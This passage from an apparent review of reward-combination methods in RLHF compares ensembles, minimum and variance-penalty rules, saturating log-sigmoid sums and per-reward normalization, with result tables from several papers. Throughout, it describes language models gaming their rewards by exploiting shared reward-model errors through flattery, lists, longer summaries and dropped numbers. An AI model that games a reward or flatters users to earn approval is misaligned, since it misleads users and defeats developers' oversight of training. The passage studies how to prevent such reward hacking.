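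Moskovitz and colleagues chose an evaluation score that would fall when training pushed the rewards too far, so their experiment can't show how often that happens with human judgments. Their method also needs some access to the true objective to find the thresholds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model, but still relies on a trusted "gold" model to find the proxy point.

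The constraint also applies to the average reward rather than to each response. In the opening example, a model could give response A 60% of the time and response B 40% of the time, and the second reward would still average 0. That may be acceptable if the second reward measures tone, but not if it measures safety.

### The minimum and the penalty for disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same purpose. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine k members:

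mean = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k

minimum = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

penalized mean = mean − c × variance of R₁, …, R_k

The minimum is safe if at least one member doesn't overrate a bad response. The penalty works if members disagree about the responses that some of them overrate. For example, if five members score a bad response 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and all score a decent one 0.8, the bad response has the higher mean, 1 against 0.8. But its minimum is 0 and its penalized mean with c = 0.5 is −1, so both the minimum and the penalty rank the decent response first.

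The researchers used a method from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023), in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. They used the gold model to label pairs of responses, then trained five smaller reward models on those labels, changing only the random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

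When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, choosing by the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the gold score, but choosing by the minimum or the penalized mean did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimization only when combined with a small penalty for diverging from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. With flipped labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but only about 20% during training on the penalized mean. Training on the mean therefore moved the language model toward responses that only some members overrated, and training on the penalized mean mostly prevented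 this.

Unlike random flips, users' liking for flattery favors a particular flaw. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, whose main finding appeared in the first section, used human annotators' choices for two of their three tasks and reached a less favorable conclusion. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the original model.

| Reward used to select summaries | Win rate |
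|---|---|
| Single reward model, average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The choice of rule mattered less than the diversity of the reward models being combined. The mean was usually among the best rules, and the minimum was worse than the alternatives overall. The researchers had to adjust the reward models before taking a minimum or median, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so one model could score every response to a request several points higher than another model did.

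No rule for combining the reward models removed the errors they all made. In the annotators' data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses from an assistant were lists. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of its responses were lists. Summaries became twice as long. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summary less informative.

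A penalty for disagreement can't correct these habits, because the members don't disagree about them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training moves responses far from the examples the reward models learned from, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite this result as a case of their theorem on shared bias.

### Little credit beyond "good enough"

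A reward can also saturate, so that further improvement earns less and less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the sum

u = Σ log σ(r_i − r_i^ref)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a difference in score into a probability, and r_i^ref is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough on quality i. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that a judge prefers the response to the reference on that quality. If the judgments of different qualities are independent for a given response, the sum is the log probability that the response is good on all of them.

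With both references at 0, response A has a 99% chance of being good on the first quality but a 27% chance on the second, and about a 27% chance of being good on both. Response B has an 82% chance on each quality and a 67% chance of being good on both. With λ = 1, ideal training on the plain sum multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7, while ideal training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of B over A by 2.5.

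Saturation also limits the gain from pushing a single reward to an extreme. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01.

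Wang and colleagues trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on annotators' choices, then used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They counted a response as a win if it beat the original model's median on both qualities, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the plain sum. The transformed sum won more often even when the trained model had moved little from the original. There is not much reward hacking at that stage, so the gain probably came from requiring both qualities. The lead was much larger when the model had moved further.

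In separate tests on one quality at a time, the transformation also reduced how often models answered in lists or told people to consult a professional. The reward models in an ensemble may share errors like these, and saturation reduces them by limiting how much reward any response can gain from them.

The results depended heavily on the choice of reference. When the researchers used 0 as the reference for every request, as in the example above, the results were worse than with the raw reward. The scores for each request can shift by a different constant, so a score of 0 has no fixed meaning. For helpfulness, the researchers therefore set each request's reference to an estimate of a high percentile of the original model's scores on that request.

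### Normalizing each reward before adding

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each request, the model writes a group of responses, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The strength of the update depends on the response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

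Training with several rewards usually means adding them and then normalizing the total. *Decomposer* (2026), about a model that turns written music into programs, points out that the reward with the largest variance can then dominate, as the thumbs reward did in an example in the section on GPT-4o. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this method also loses information. Suppose two responses are each scored on two pass-or-fail tests. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so a response that passes both tests gets the same advantage as one that passes only one.

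Their method normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

advantage of response j = Σ w_i (r_ij − mean_i)/sd_i

The rule then rescales the results across the whole training batch. Before this rescaling, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41. The rule assumes that, apart from the weights, a typical difference on one reward matters as much as a typical difference on another.

This would help in the GPT-4o example. In a group of two, the gap between the two scores is the same size for every normalized reward, so the primary reward, with 90% of the weight, determines the order.

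But normalization also magnifies meaningless differences. If a correctness reward gives all replies to a greeting nearly the same score, the remaining differences may be noise, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes them as large as any real difference. In a group of two, normalization also discards the size of the difference between the scores, which is why A and B tie. If the group includes a third response that scores 0 on both rewards, B leads A by 0.80 to 0.18.

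Liu and colleagues tested the method on rewards that a program can check. The first two rows below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools, averaged over five runs. The last two are for a model of about the same size solving problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens.

| Measure | Before training | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
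|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool use, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

The method was better on nearly every measure for these small models. For two larger models, the accuracy gains were less consistent, and the older method was slightly more accurate on some mathematics tests.

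### Making one reward conditional on another

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights often had little effect. The length limit was much easier to learn than the mathematics, and the model learned it within about 100 steps while its accuracy fell. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

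They got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows a seven-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Add, then normalize; length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Normalize, then add; length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Add, then normalize; length conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% |
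| Normalize, then add; length conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition made responses somewhat longer but raised accuracy under both methods. The year's test has only 30 problems, so the gain from 53.1% to 57.7%, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, amounts to between one and two problems. With the condition, changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects.

Han and colleagues proposed a similar rule for Meta AI, under which a heart would count only if the response was also helpful. The mathematics result supports the idea, but a program can check answers to competition problems with near certainty. A helpfulness model can make mistakes, and the language model may learn to exploit them to meet the condition.

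Another option is to change the weights automatically. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that fixed weights give the same total to very different sets of scores, so training drifts toward whichever reward is easiest to raise. Their method increases the weight on rewards that lag, fluctuate or stop improving, and reduces it on those already near their maximum. It produced more balanced scores and better performance than fixed weights in reasoning, in answers with citations and in open-ended tasks. But it could backfire if a user signal is biased. If the only remaining way to get more hearts is to flatter people, hearts will stop improving and the method will raise their weight. A threshold like those of Moskovitz and colleagues would stop the weight from rising once hearts reached the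 chosen level.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a method for assigning each reward to the parts of a response that earned it. The paper notes that normalization still credits every token equally, though a format check may concern only a few of them. The method compares the model's predictions for each token with and without the information that the check uses, and gives more credit to tokens whose predictions change. Models trained this way learned faster and performed better than those trained with the alternatives on database queries, tool use and instructions with several requirements. A thumbs-up does not include comparable information about which words the user liked.

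### Flattery under each rule

None of these rules can identify a bias that all the rewards share. The next table uses the biases from the first section, which are 2 per unit of flattery for thumbs-up ratings, 1 for return visits and −1 for a survey a week later. The plain response has a value of 1 and no flattery, so it scores 1 on every signal. The flattering response has a value of 0.5 and one unit of flattery, so it scores 2.5 on thumbs-up, 1.5 on return visits and −0.5 on the survey. Each cell gives the plain response's result first.

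| Rule | Thumbs-up and return visits | Thumbs-up and survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Thumbs-up, if the other signal is at least 0 | 1 and 2.5 | 1 and ruled out |
| Minimum | 1 and 1.5 | 1 and −0.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 and 1.88 | 1 and −0.13 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −0.63 and −0.28 | −0.63 and −1.05 |
| Sum after normalizing each signal | −1.41 and 1.41 | 0 and 0 |

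With thumbs-up and return visits, every rule ranks the flattering response first. A response that scores higher on every signal always ranks first if the combined score rises with each signal. Only the penalty for disagreement could change the ranking, but here c would have to exceed 4, and a penalty that large would also reject many good responses.

Saturation weakens the effect. In ideal training with λ = 1, the simple sum multiplies the odds of the flattering response over the plain one by 7.4, while the sum of log-sigmoids multiplies them by 1.4. Holding each signal at a fixed level would also limit total flattery, but developers would need a measure without the shared bias to choose that level.

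When the survey is used, four rules rank the plain response first: the minimum, the disagreement penalty, the threshold and the log-sigmoids. The equal-weight sum and the normalized sum produce a tie. The four rules are useful even if nobody has measured the biases, because a low score on one signal can outweigh a high score on the other.

Taking the minimum can also overcorrect. If the flattering response had a true value of 1.5, it would be better than the plain one, but the minimum would still rank it lower because of its survey score of 0.5. A weighted sum with 1/3 on thumbs-up and 2/3 on the survey would score it at exactly 1.5. A weighted sum is therefore better when developers know the biases well, and the minimum is safer when they don't.

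### Few tests with real users

Most of this evidence comes from rewards that differ from user signals in important ways.

| Experiment | Source of the rewards | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Automatic text measures | Other automatic measures |
| Coste and colleagues | Labels from a "gold" model | The same "gold" model |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Annotators' choices; a factual-consistency model | A larger reward model; PaLM 2 |
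| Wang and colleagues | Annotators' choices | A larger reward model; PaLM 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Programs that check answers | Standard tests |
| Han and colleagues | Users' hearts; annotators' choices | Users; reward models |

Of these teams, only Han and colleagues used real user signals, and they kept the weights fixed. The closest test of another rule with real users is the satisfaction cutoff in Google's video recommender. Unlike a language model, the recommender can't generate new content to pass the cutoff.

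User signals may also be too noisy for some of the rules. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts. A model's retention predictions for two replies to the same message might differ only slightly, and mostly because of noise. Normalization would enlarge that noise to the scale of the other rewards. A rule that takes the minimum reward could then rank the replies largely by noise whenever predicted retention was the lowest score.

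Correlations between the rewards would make thresholds harder to choose. On Meta AI, hearts generally correlated with helpfulness but conflicted with safety. By Moskovitz and colleagues' reasoning, Meta couldn't set a limit for hearts by training on hearts alone. It would have to vary all three rewards together and track a separate measure of whether users were better off, which its experiment did not include.
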